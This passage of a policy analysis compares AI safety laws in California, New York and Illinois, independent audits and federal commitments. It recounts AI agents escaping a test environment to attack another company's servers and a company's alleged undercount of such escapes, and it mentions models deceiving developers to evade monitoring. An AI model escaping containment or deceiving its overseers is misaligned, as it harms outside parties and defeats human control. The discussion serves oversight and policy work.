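Critics of SB 53 say that the state has no good way to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In the two OpenAI disputes, a non-profit and a magazine did the checking in public, which supports this argument.

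*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, is more hopeful. It describes the act as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what the companies claim. The report treats much of the verification as unfinished. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incoming information about incidents, and it needs better capacity to evaluate models. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so they know both sides of the bargain well but aren't disinterested.

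The act supports the critics on one point. It gives no agency the right to test a model or to inspect a developer's records routinely. The state can check whether the documents exist and whether they contradict each other. Beyond that, it relies on three sources:

- Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report dangers and violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.
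- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
- The attorney general can investigate and issue subpoenas.

The narrow definition of a critical safety incident covers a developer's loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt. KQED explained that the models "were told to hack", but not to break into another company's servers. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days.

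The incident might still have counted under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But that heading excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and it requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. So OpenAI could have argued that the act did not require it to report the most serious known escape of AI agents. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

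The attorney general's investigation uncovered more than the act's reporting rules did. His office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public about only 27 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests, but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. The two numbers may partly reflect different definitions of an incident. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which apply to all companies. OpenAI has said it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

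From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report will aggregate the incidents and leave out names, so readers won't be able to compare companies. It may also be very short if the definition of a critical safety incident stays as it is.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act closely follow California's law. All three laws require frameworks, disclosure and incident reports.

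| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Outside checks | The developer discloses how far third parties were involved | The developer discloses whether it used third parties | An independent auditor checks compliance every year |
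| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Reports required |

Fox News gives the starting year for New York, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) the dates for Illinois.

New York's main addition is an office to oversee developers. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) describes it as one part of an apparently coordinated set of laws, along with disclosure in California and audits in Illinois. A specialised office could learn to notice when a reported test is weak. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

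The first version of the RAISE Act also included a duty to bring in third parties. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), this duty was removed during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. The Illinois bill kept its version of the duty and passed the state's House of Representatives unanimously.

The Illinois audit is the biggest difference between the three laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it a safety audit of frontier models, which can mislead because the audit checks the developer's process and doesn't test the models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as an audit of the developer's compliance, and the NYU centre adds that the auditor compares the company with its own standards. An auditor could therefore confirm that Norvik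 ran its 40 simulated attacks, compared the result with its threshold and got the required signatures, without running any attacks itself.

Even so, such an audit would have been useful in February 2026. An auditor would have had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex's high cybersecurity rating was enough to trigger the safeguards, and could have asked OpenAI for drafts, emails and test results that the Midas Project never saw. A yearly audit would normally have come months after the release, but a company that expects one has good reason to remove ambiguous sentences from its framework beforehand.

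AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against writing a particular test or threshold into a statute, but it is less persuasive against audits, because an auditor can check a company against the company's own current framework without the law having to keep up with the technology.

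### Making the reported tests checkable

Researchers have proposed two ways to improve on a summary that nobody can check. One is to standardise what a company reports about each test, and the other is to let an outsider see what the company leaves out.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, belongs to the first group. It covers the tests in model reports, starting with benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers, and comes with a three-page template. It is meant to show what a test measured, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the company's decisions. An evaluation card would be a short standard document attached to each test, much as a model card accompanies a model.

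The difference for a reader could be considerable. Instead of one sentence about staying below a threshold, a standardised report from Norvik might look like this:

| Question | Answer in the report |
|---|---|
| What did the test measure? | Whether the model could take over a simulated company network without human help |
| How many tasks were there? | 40 |
| How many attempts did the model get at each? | One |
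| What was the result? | 6 of 40, or 15% |
| Which result would have been unacceptable? | 50% or more |
| When did the company set that threshold? | Before the test, without specifying the number of attempts |

Any expert who read the third and last rows would ask what happens with ten attempts. Norvik could safely publish all of these answers. Chemical and biological tests contain more sensitive content, so a developer may have to describe some questions only in general terms.

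A template can't show that the answers are true, so somebody has to check them against the logs. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose giving outside auditors secure access to non-public information so they can verify AI companies' safety and security claims. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of a particular system. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

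Accountants make a similar distinction between a full audit of a company's books and a quicker review, and investors know the difference. For AI companies, "audited" could currently mean that someone spent a week reading documents the company had selected, or that a team had access to the training logs for a year. Stating the level of the audit would keep the first from being mistaken for the second. The company would still usually choose and pay its auditor, a problem also seen in New York City's hiring audits.

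### What METR saw at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an outside review based on confidential data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how fast the company's models were improving. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

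METR had access to internal data that the public can't see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up as well. This is plausible, because if the evidence shows which methods make research faster, publishing it would give those methods to competitors and could increase the risk being assessed. But Anthropic would also benefit commercially from keeping the evidence secret.

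An outsider can read METR's estimate but can't check how it follows from the data. If a critic thinks the true factor is 1.5 or 3, the published version doesn't contain the evidence to settle the disagreement. Readers have to trust METR's competence and independence, as investors trust an accountant, but without the professional rules and legal liability that accountants face.

METR's review still found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, which a reader could hardly have discovered from the report alone. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

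Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact and describes the redactions itself. The episode suggests a better rule, in which an evaluator that has seen the full version could state whether the redactions change what a reader would conclude, and how much of its own conclusion depends on the redacted material. METR did part of this by making clear that the missing evidence was the most informative.

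### Federal audit commitments

The federal government has opposed state regulation of AI, but in September 2026 it adopted one of the ideas California had dropped. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Duball calls a self-regulatory framework in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

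Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House announced both dates on 3 December.

The companies will therefore have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Oddly, though, an auditor who starts on 1 January will have no common minimum standard for another month, and until then can only compare each company with its own rules. The auditors could compare the six companies on the same points if the standards are specific, for example about who must approve a release and which test results that person must see. Vague standards would leave them with the same difficulty as readers of OpenAI's framework.

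Auditing internal controls also differs from testing a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, does test models before release, under agreements, also voluntary, with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to CSIS.

A company that dismissed its auditor next year would break a promise to the White House but might not break the law. In California, an existing law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so if a company writes the outside audit into its framework, the attorney general can sue when the audit doesn't take place.
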